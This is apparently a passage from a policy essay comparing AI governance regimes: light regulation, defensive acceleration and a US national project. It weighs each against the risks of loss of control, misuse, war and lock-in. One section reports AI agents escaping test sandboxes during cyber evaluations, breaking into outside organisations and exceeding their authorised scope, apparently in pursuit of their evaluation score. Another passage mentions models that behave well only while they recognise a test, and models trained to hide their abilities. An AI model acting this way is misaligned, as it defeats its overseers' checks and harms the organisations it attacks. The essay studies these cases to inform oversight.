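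The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. No part of the package had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The Democrats then won both houses in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion.

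The European Union has gone furthest in regulating private developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. Providers of the most advanced models must address large-scale risks, which explicitly include loss of control and biological incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The EU can also shut a company out of its market. The AI Office was adding 38 people to do this work, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

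The office used its powers within a month, sending its first binding requests for information on 29 August. Some covered model security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

| Arrangement | Legal force | What it adds | Who can act on a failure |
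|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety policies | None by themselves | Capability tests, thresholds for safeguards | The company |
| White House accord | None | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | The company and its board |
| California's frontier law | In force | Published safety framework, incident reports | The state, through fines |
| EU AI Act | In force | Duty to assess and reduce large-scale risks | The AI Office, through evaluations, corrections, fines and loss of market access |
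| FRONTIER Act | A bill | Incident reports, independent reviews | Federal authorities, if Congress passes it |

### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in an environment that should have had no internet access. Its agents, AI systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

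Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. A set-up error at a testing partner had given the model real internet access when it should have been working in a simulation, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). The faulty evaluations went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so at least three months passed between the earliest of them and the disclosure.

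In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told a panel of scientific experts about incidents in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators had lost control of agents. The targets included companies and websites in Europe, Australia and the United States, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

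None of these incidents came close to disempowering humanity. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded in August after investigating the Hugging Face attack that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation scored them. These were also hacking tests, so it is not very surprising that the systems hacked. The Anthropic cases are even weaker evidence about what the models were pursuing, because people had connected the models to the real internet by mistake.

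The incidents bear on two of the conditions for loss of control that Bengio and colleagues name: a tendency to undermine human control and enough access to do harm. OpenAI's agents went outside their authorised scope to pursue something connected with their score, and some people worry that much stronger systems will do the same. At both companies, the barrier between a test and the outside world failed. If a developer can't reliably contain today's agents, there is little reason to trust it to contain more capable ones.

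For judging the regime, though, how people found out matters more than the agents' goals. None of the accord's four layers requires a company to tell the government or the public about an incident. The federal draft would have given companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such a deadline helps when a company knows about an incident and keeps quiet, but much less when the company hasn't noticed it, so the monitoring in the first layer may turn out to be the accord's most useful part.

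Few governments are ready to receive such reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

The European investigation shows how slow an outside check can be even where the law is strong. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. It received the replies on 24 November, about four months after the companies' first disclosures. In early December officials were planning to open formal proceedings that month or in January, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the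 replies, and it had not imposed any penalty.

The AI Act's exemptions for research also pose a legal difficulty, and some lawyers think the Act does not cover a model still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. On this reading, the regulator can act only after containment has failed. That may be adequate for a break-in at one company, but it is a poor fit for loss of control, because a sufficiently capable system might be impossible to stop after its first escape. The exemption may be narrower than that, since the Act also obliges providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce dangers arising from development, and the companies may well test the point in court.

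Meanwhile, the companies stopped some of their own work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, another agent got past an internet restriction during training. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it halted external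 cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These sacrifices count against the view that private developers will never slow down unless forced to. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when it had done enough to start again. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident of having additional safeguards, but no outsider had to agree that it had them.

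### Why one company's pause is costly

Suppose five AI companies are about equally advanced and one of them stops for six months to study a safety problem. The other four carry on, so the danger to everyone else falls only a little, while the company that stopped loses customers, staff and perhaps investors. Mengesha describes this kind of safety as a public good, whose benefits are spread over everyone while the losses are concentrated on whoever slows down. Firms therefore invest too little in safety even when they would all prefer a safer industry.

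Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players could avert a catastrophe by contributing enough to a common fund. When players did not know where the threshold for catastrophe lay or how bad it would be, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. Developers are in much the same position, because nobody knows at what level of capability AI becomes uncontrollable.

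Anthropic's safety policy is a good case because the company has made caution part of its identity. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals also allow it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous threshold without them.

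It is reasonable for a developer to promise to pause only if it has a significant lead, because if the most careful developer stops alone, a less careful one takes its place at the frontier, and the world may be no safer. But in a close race nobody has a significant lead, so the promise lapses when competition is fiercest and developers have the least time for caution. If every company adopted the same rule, none would pause, even if all of them sincerely preferred to.

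OpenAI and Anthropic did pause later that year, so competition does not rule out every pause. But those pauses lasted weeks, applied to part of each company's work, and followed embarrassing public failures. Barnett and Scher think that alignment may need decades of research. Even if it needed only two or three years, a company would probably not stop for that long while its rivals kept selling.

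A binding rule could stop all developers at once, so that no company bore the cost of stopping alone. Partly for this reason, several company leaders were calling for a coordinated slowdown by September. Mengesha proposes a milder approach, in which developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans with a public authority in advance, stating what they would do if certain events occurred. The authority would keep these plans in a registry, where competitors could see one another's plans before a crisis. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if one of those events occurred and it failed to follow its plan. But companies have a reason to resist this approach, because vague commitments leave them more room to bargain with regulators and rivals.

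Companies could also coordinate without the state. Barnett and Scher ask whether antitrust law would obstruct this, and the accord doesn't settle the question. Its signatories have agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, but standards are much easier to agree on than when to stop development.

### How private development looks to rivals

Light regulation has an advantage over a government project in avoiding war. Chief executives and boards run the work, much of it looks like ordinary business, and the US government does not openly signal that it intends to disempower China. Barnett and Scher think China would therefore feel less need to race or to sabotage American development. They still rate the risk of war as mid, because private companies could produce a decisive military lead just as a government project could. In one ending they consider plausible, the United States uses such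 a lead to force other countries into agreements.

The reassurance depends on a rival believing that the companies are separate from the state, and American policy in 2026 has made that separation less clear. The June order set up classified benchmarks. Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to ensure, in his words, that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Leaders of both parties in the House backed new limits on chip exports, and one proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them, according to Lau and colleagues. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that the companies are contractors in a national effort, whatever their legal status. However, the two governments have also agreed to hold talks on AI.

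The escaped agents add a danger that Barnett and Scher did not discuss under this heading. So far the reported targets have mostly been companies and websites in the United States and friendly countries. If a company's agent broke into a Chinese military network, officials in Beijing would have to decide whether it was an accident or an attack, and the company might not know at first that its own agent was responsible. OpenAI needed about a week to work that out in July, which would be a long time in a crisis.

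Barnett and Scher expect foreign states to steal the parameters of frontier models unless the government helps protect them. Theft would reduce an American lead, giving rivals less reason to strike first, but it would also bring more competitors into the race. Both effects are hard to measure, and a middle rating seems about right.

### Private power and its checks

Competition between several developers seems to make permanent tyranny less likely. No single organisation controls the best AI, and a government that wanted to replace its soldiers and officials with loyal AI would have to get it from firms with other customers. Barnett and Scher accept that competition may make a seizure of power less likely, but they consider the net effect unclear. Even with many developers, AI could concentrate wealth on a huge scale, and someone who wanted power could still use methods such as extortion.

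Under the accord, the final layer of oversight for each company is a committee of its own board. The public has no vote on the committee, and the outside auditor reports to the company. This matters more than it would for ordinary products, because the people who decide whom the models obey would hold a kind of power that boards have no experience supervising.

Light regulation doesn't keep politicians away from that power either. Lau and colleagues recount that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November and returned 11 days later, after Trump and the vice president pressed the directors to reinstate him. The federal government has also taken financial stakes in technology companies such as Intel. Politicians need no statute to apply this kind of pressure, so a president can have a good deal of informal influence over the most important firms even under light regulation.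 A statute would at least give courts and legislators something to enforce.

Ordinary politics remains the strongest check. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate in November. The new majority has promised to investigate AI companies and the government's dealings with them. Voters can still correct mistakes by replacing their lawmakers over AI, which supports a mid rating rather than a high one. How long they can do so will depend on how much power the companies accumulate.

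### The case for a light touch

Defenders of light regulation argue that it lets companies bring useful systems to market quickly and does not require governments to build a new bureaucracy first. Barnett and Scher list both speed and ease of implementation among its advantages. Delay also harms patients if AI would have found them a treatment sooner.

The argument for flexibility has merit. Methods of testing AI change quickly, and a law that fixed one of them might soon require companies to run obsolete tests. The accord avoids this by not prescribing any testing method. Legislatures move slowly by comparison. Obernolte called the progress of his own package "a frustratingly slow process", as Saxena reported. In Europe, lawmakers postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products. But flexibility also lets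 a company revise a promise when keeping it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic's rewritten policy illustrates.

Officials and industry groups also object to a patchwork of state laws. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a congressional hearing in January that large, wealthy firms cope best with fifty sets of rules (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026). Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the patchwork could disrupt innovation at a critical time (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands*, 2026).

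This is an argument for uniform rules, which can be strict. A single national law requiring audits every six months would replace the patchwork, but it would not be light regulation. If the patchwork favours the largest firms, it is also odd that major technology companies have been lobbying Congress to replace it. They may expect the federal standard to be weaker than the state laws it overrides.

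The strongest argument for light regulation is that it gives governments fewer powers to abuse. If a government can license, inspect and shut down every AI project, later officials might use those powers against political opponents or to favour friendly companies. People who worry more about tyranny than about misaligned AI could reasonably choose light regulation for this reason, as long as they also have an answer to the private power it leaves in place.

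The two sides come closest to agreeing on disclosure and auditing. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates supported these measures. They cost relatively little. They also leave decisions about training with the companies, so they can do little about a company that accurately discloses a danger and then carries on.

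### Whether the regime can last

Barnett and Scher call light regulation untenable, partly because they expect governments to step in as AI becomes more powerful. They also say that nobody has set out a satisfactory plan for continuing on the present course without a major risk of extinction.

The word "untenable" covers two separate claims. One is a political prediction that governments will abandon the regime, and the other is a judgement that it is too dangerous to keep. A dangerous arrangement can last a long time if everyone with the power to change it benefits from it or distrusts the alternatives.

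Barnett and Scher's prediction that governments would become more involved has held up fairly well so far. In the nineteen months since their agenda appeared, the EU has begun to enforce binding duties, the White House has moved from voluntary access to a signed accord with deadlines, and a federal bill with mandatory audits has gained sponsors in both parties. After the elections, more than two dozen House members formed or joined an AI safety caucus that intends to respond when AI systems malfunction. One group of business leaders has called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

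So far, however, they have added to the regime without replacing it. No Western government has taken over a frontier developer, and the companies still choose what to train. There is also pressure for lighter regulation. Even after the summer's break-ins, the White House chose what Trump called "self-policing". Kratsios told Congress that the administration was pushing back against global AI governance and against foreign rules that it considers stifling. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, so a large fine for OpenAI or Anthropic could start a trade dispute. Barnett and Scher themselves ask whether countries might loosen their rules to attract investment.

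Barnett and Scher also gave no date, which makes the prediction hard to refute. A sensible test is whether a government gains the legal power to stop a dangerous training run before the model leaves the company, and the staff to know when to use it. The accord gives nobody that power. The EU can close its market to a finished model, but a company could go on training and using the model elsewhere. If Congress or another legislature created that power, it would be fair to say that light regulation had ended, even if the same companies were still developing the models.

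The new rules deserve some credit for reducing danger, though perhaps not enough to change the regime's ranking. If they lowered the risk of loss of control from high to mid, light regulation would avoid all four catastrophes about 51 per cent of the time instead of 40, on the same invented numbers as before. It would still rank below deterrence by sabotage, at 56 per cent. Misuse accounts for most of the remaining risk, and its high rating comes largely from open-weight models, which no auditor can recall.

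## Wide release backed by stronger defences

Some people would accept that nobody can recall an open-weight model and focus on making the world harder to attack. Under their proposed regime, AI spreads widely while governments, companies and donors speed up protective technology, such as software that finds its own flaws, tests that detect new viruses early and filters that clean indoor air.

### Two routes to the same policy

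Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called the idea defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, answered enthusiasts who wanted to speed up technology of every kind. He agreed that delay does great harm, but thought people should choose which technologies to speed up. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, sets two conditions, both of which an air filter meets. A technology should help defenders more than attackers, and it should do so without giving central authorities more power.

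The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar policy from a very different view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and they regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. They want governments to build resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm. Most of the measures they list, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help however AI turns out. But they accept that open model releases and competition between developers, which would help if AI is a normal technology, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

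*AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects their view of AI but says their policy conclusions may be correct for the opposite reason. It argues that if AI is abnormal, slowing down defences while adversaries improve their weapons is even more dangerous. However, it also calls for the West to keep control of AI's direction, which is hard to combine with giving AI to everyone.

### Why advocates expect it to prevent lock-in

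Fear of permanent tyranny is one of Buterin's main reasons for wanting AI to spread. He cites a Chinese proverb about the emperor being far away. Despots had limited attention and had to work through local officials, so opponents always had somewhere to hide and regroup. AI could remove those limits. Buterin observes that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he worries that similar tools would let a political elite of 500, or even a board of five, control a whole country.

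Wide release is supposed to prevent this in two ways. If many people have good AI, no ruler has a monopoly on it. And if people can protect themselves, they have less reason to submit to a protector. Buterin argues that where attack is easy, the world faces either repeated danger of catastrophe or a protector who stays in charge permanently.

Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about the powers a government would need to stop AI from spreading. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the government would have to license models and restrict open-weight releases, and that each later technology would bring similar demands. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations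 undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

The case is good but incomplete, because a freely released model still needs chips to run on. A company with many data centres can run far more copies than a citizen with one computer. A dictator's police can also download the model that dissidents use to write leaflets, and use it to read everyone's messages. Wide release would therefore make a single global tyranny harder to establish, but it might strengthen some existing national ones.

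### Where defence has the advantage

The offence-defence balance describes whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. It varies by field and depends on who uses the capability. If AI made both sides ten times better, the balance might look unchanged. *The Dual Use Gap* argues that people without the defensive tools would still be in more danger than before, because attackers would exploit their mistakes much faster.

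Defenders have advantages in cybersecurity. A software company that finds a flaw can send one patch to millions of machines, and it knows its own code better than an outsider does. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have been better than people at finding certain flaws for years, and although anyone could download them, they became a standard tool of defence. Google has since added language models to its fuzzers.

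In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) expects cybersecurity to strongly favour defenders in the end. If everyone has excellent bug-finding AI, developers can run it on each new version of their software and fix the flaws before release, leaving little for an attacker with the same AI to exploit. He admits that he is more optimistic than most specialists, and that an attacker who had such a tool first would find many flaws.

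The transition to stronger defences could be dangerous, though. A patch protects only the machines that install it, and publishing it shows attackers where to look. The security expert Bruce Schneier warned in September that AI is good at working backwards from a patch to an attack, so patches now need to be installed "immediately" (Schneier (2026)). His blog also carries a researcher's account of using a coding agent to exploit a voting-scanner flaw that had been public for nearly four years. With only public data, the researcher could analyse how people had voted in Georgia's May 2026 primary. Twenty-one states use the affected scanners.

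Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at particular risk. They would fund AI-assisted security tests for these organisations and pay people who report flaws. Buterin suggests making equipment owners legally liable if an AI takes over their equipment to do catastrophic harm, which would give them a reason to secure it.

Defence is harder in biology than in software because protection can't be distributed like a software patch. An attacker needs only one successful release, while defenders must design, test, manufacture and deliver a vaccine, and people must then agree to take it. British and American regulators authorised their first Covid vaccines in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast.

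Buterin therefore puts much of his hope in measures that work against any airborne disease and can be in place before an attack. He guesses that better air would cut transmission fourfold, that telling people at once when they are infected would cut it threefold, and that strengthening the immune system would cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission eighteenfold. In a population without immunity, each case of a disease like measles would normally cause about 15 more. With these measures, it would cause fewer than one, so an outbreak would die out.

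The result depends heavily on how many people adopt the measures. If each measure covered only half of the occasions on which people infect one another, independently of the other two, transmission would fall about threefold instead of eighteenfold. Each measles case would still cause about five more. A disease that spreads from each case to three other people without the measures would be roughly at the point where it stops growing.

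Buterin made these estimates in reply to AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by then, the second strongest AI can install filters and sensors in buildings. This is a fair reply to the scenario, but it is less reassuring about a terrorist who gets help from AI before robots can install the filters. Buterin's story of a city that stops a pandemic with pocket air testers is set in 2042.

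### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest public trial of how much AI helps with biological work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The chatbots ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, which makes the trial more relevant to open-weight models.

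Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond the goal of each task and some safety training. The five tasks together represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The assessors did not know which group a participant belonged to.

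| Result | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the main measure was not statistically significant, and the estimate is very imprecise because only nine people finished. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the trial doesn't rule out a substantial benefit.

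There were signs of a smaller effect. The chatbot group grew cells about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of that group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that chatbots raised success on a typical task about 1.4 times (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

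The chatbots often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and over the eight weeks, people with chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping. The chatbots' high scores on written biology tests evidently did not give their users an equally large advantage in the lab.

These results apply to models from mid-2025, which companies have since replaced. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and people may have become better at using them. The participants were also beginners working alone, so we can learn little from the trial about how much AI would help trained biologists or a team with more time.

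Even a modest benefit could matter if many people tried. If each of twenty independent attempts had a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64 per cent. If each had a 7 per cent chance, it would be 77 per cent. These figures are not estimates of the risk of terrorism, because the trial's tasks fall well short of making a weapon and real attackers would not start with a stocked laboratory. The trial also lends some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that biological terrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since five beginners completed the central tasks without a chatbot.

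### How long defenders have

Defenders can get a head start if they use the best closed models before attackers can download equally good ones. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the frontier. The estimate is loose, and a short gap helps their argument. The lag for a particular dangerous skill could also differ from the lag in general ability. They conclude that governments should hurry to build defences because restrictions can delay access by only months.

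The months that a society spends exposed are roughly

*D* − (*L* + *A*),

where *D* is the time needed to put a defence in place after a closed model first acquires a dangerous capability, *L* is the lag before an open-weight model has it too, and *A* is the time an attacker then needs to use it. If the result is negative, the defence arrives first.

As an invented example, suppose the lag is four months and attackers can exploit a software flaw at once. A company that patches within a month is safe with three months to spare, but a hospital that takes two years is exposed for 20 months. Fitting air filters across a country might take ten years, so even if a biological attacker needed six months to prepare an attack, people would be exposed for more than nine years. Developing a vaccine against an unknown pathogen is harder still, because much of the work can't begin until someone has identified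 the pathogen.

If developers published the weights of their best models on the day they finished them, *L* would be zero. A safer version would give defenders access first and everyone else later. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves think good pre-release evaluations could favour defenders by giving them time to prepare. The lag may also shrink as training gets cheaper. Buterin notes that a failed Californian bill applied to models costing over $100 million to train, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a leading model for about $6 million.

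OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the need for defence the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though he added that it must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). But advancing the frontier faster doesn't by itself give defenders more time. If open-weight models stay four months behind the frontier, defenders still have four months to prepare, and the attacks they face are more dangerous.

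### Whether defence must succeed everywhere

Barnett and Scher's main objection is that defences would have to work in every important field. An attacker who can't get through a well-defended computer network can turn to biology or to a weapon nobody has invented yet. Countries normally threaten retaliation to discourage attacks they can't block, but Barnett and Scher point out that this is no use against people such as suicide terrorists. If there were ten kinds of attack and each defence had an independent 95 per cent chance of holding, the chance that they all held would be about 60 per cent.

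Advocates can reply that defences could keep attackers from obtaining the materials and equipment for a biological weapon, even if they can't stop the weapon itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is the best point to intervene. Suppliers could screen orders for synthetic DNA, and governments could track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps. Participants in the trial already had everything they needed in the laboratory, so their success rates don't measure how well such controls would work.

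Barnett and Scher agree that strong supply-chain controls would make the plan more viable, but say these controls would probably require much more government involvement. Screening DNA orders looks relatively cheap, and is a form of nonproliferation applied to materials instead of models. This is consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's position. They object that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, but a biological weapon does depend on physical supplies.

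This reply works well for known biological threats but less well for others. A purely digital attack requires no special materials, and a government with its own laboratories can ignore a supplier's rules. For each new weapon, somebody would have to identify a bottleneck before an attacker got through it. Many agencies would also have to coordinate this work, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government has a poor record of such coordination.

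### The regime against the four criteria

Barnett and Scher's table has no separate row for this regime, so the ratings in the second column below are not theirs. These ratings assume that governments actually pay for the defences.

| Catastrophe | Light-touch, as Barnett and Scher rated it | Wide release with stronger defences |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | High | High |
| Misuse | High | Mid if biological defences arrive in time, otherwise high |
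| War | Mid | Mid |
| Lock-in | Mid | Low for a single global tyranny |

This approach could reduce the risk of war in some ways and raise it in others. If rivals have similar AI, neither is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, so both have less reason to strike first. Buterin regards the urge to beat China as a danger for this reason. Software patches and air filters also threaten nobody, but a missile shield could undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. Wide release would also give strong hacking tools to smaller states and criminal groups, and a great power might blame their attacks on its rival.

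The regime is weakest against loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly broke traffic laws on the way, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Such testing is less reassuring if a system can recognise a test and behave well until it ends, as some frontier models already do in part. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this deception as an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a model's internal workings.

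Buterin takes the danger more seriously. He thinks a hostile AI could wipe out humanity easily only if it were far ahead of everyone else. If other people had capable AI and good defences, an attack might partly fail, and that risk could deter the AI from trying. He says this requires that the hostile AI does not control all the local forces responsible for physical security, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and does not dominate information so completely that people see no need to defend themselves.

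A commenter in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that the most powerful AI systems at any time must be aligned, even if weaker ones need not be. Having many systems also helps less if developers train them in similar ways, because the systems may share the same faults. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about software, citing the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

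On the invented numbers used earlier, with misuse risk at mid and lock-in risk at low, this regime would avoid all four catastrophes about 56 per cent of the time, the same as sabotage. If biological defences came too late and misuse risk stayed high, the figure would be 43 per cent, just above the 40 per cent for light-touch. Reducing both misuse and loss-of-control risk to mid would raise the figure to 71 per cent.

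Buterin thought the strongest criticism of his original d/acc essay was that superintelligence might arrive within years, long before the defences were ready. If liability rules proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an authorisation each week, and nobody could authorise one machine without authorising the rest. Consumer devices would be exempt, so people could still run downloaded models on them. The proposal would also give central bodies a power that d/acc otherwise tries to avoid, and the controls would have to be in place before an emergency.

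## A United States national project

A national project would keep the most capable AI in as few hands as possible, the opposite of wide release. The US government would take control of frontier development, guard the models and the methods behind them, reach superintelligence before China, and use its lead to set terms for everyone else. It could take over the leading companies, back one of them, or partner with several. Barnett and Scher compare the project to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, each of which cost about half a per cent of US national income in its peak years. The same share today would be around $150 billion a year.

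A United States national project was rated low risk for misuse and high risk for loss of control, war and lock-in. Its supporters mostly accept that it is dangerous but think the alternatives are worse.

### Three versions of the plan

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on alignment at OpenAI until the company dismissed him in 2024. That June he published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. In one essay, *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no government that understood superintelligence would leave it to a start-up. He expects AI companies, cloud providers and the government to form a joint venture, much as the Pentagon works with Boeing. The companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, describes this as the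 largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported it. Eventually, even its adversaries would do better by accepting the offer than by competing. The strategy needs close cooperation between companies and governments, but Amodei does not call for merging the companies, so it could coexist with fairly light domestic regulation.

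The most literal proposal for a national project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. According to the news site MeriTalk, the first of the Commission's 32 recommendations in November 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission wanted the government to fund AI and data-centre companies through long contracts, so private firms would still do much of the building. The recommendation covered getting AGI first but set no terms for China afterwards.

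Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a forecast, and *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes that forecast. Armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computers, but governments usually buy these from private firms without taking over the industry. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence will be more like nuclear weapons than like the internet. It would probably resemble both, so precedent does little to show whether his forecast is right.

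### Keeping the lead and stopping theft

For the plan to work, six things have to go right, in roughly this order.

| Condition | What follows if it fails | Main catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the lead over China | China sets the terms, or both countries race to the end with no time for caution | Loss of control, lock-in |
| Stop theft | Rivals, and perhaps terrorists, get the same AI | Misuse, loss of control |
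| Avoid attack | Sabotage escalates, or a rival strikes first | War |
| Keep control of the systems | AI takes power from winners and losers alike | Loss of control |
| Turn the lead into lasting advantage | Rivals keep their deterrent and the race continues with more dangerous weapons | War, misuse |
| Avoid abuse of power at home | A leader or small group uses AI to stay in power | Lock-in |

If the six conditions were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, all six would hold about 26 per cent of the time. Raising each chance to 90 per cent would give 53 per cent. These figures are invented. Some failures would also be fairly harmless. Barnett and Scher also consider a project that stalls because it needs more compute than the United States has, or because automated research brings diminishing returns. Such a project would waste money, though it might still have frightened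 a rival into acting rashly.

On the first condition, Aschenbrenner expected American companies' better algorithms to give them the equivalent of a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger within a few years. But in *The Free World Must Prevail*, another essay in the series, he describes how China could catch up. It had added about as much electricity capacity over the previous decade as the United States has in total, and he expects power to limit the largest clusters more than chips will. Chinese chips cost perhaps two or three times as much for the same performance, but a determined government could afford that because making the chips accounts for only a small part of a data centre's cost.

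Amodei was more optimistic about chips in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He thought China was several years behind in mass-producing frontier chips, and that the critical period would probably fall within those years. This advantage depends on American companies not selling China the chips it can't make.

The government would also have to know how large its lead was. This would be hard to tell, because a developer can train a model to hide its abilities from anyone without a password, and a country can run its best project in secret.

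Theft could quickly eliminate the lead. A trained model is a file, and Aschenbrenner thinks someone could explain the key algorithms behind it in an hour-long call. If a less cautious country stole both, it could race ahead while the Americans paused to run safety tests. He doubts any private company could stop determined Chinese intelligence services from stealing its models. Under his plan, researchers would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, and the government would physically guard the data centres.

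This is one of the better arguments for government control, because only a state has the intelligence services and legal powers to guard a site to this standard. It is a weaker argument for a single project, since a government that can guard one such site can perhaps guard three or four.

### Whether strength prevents an attack

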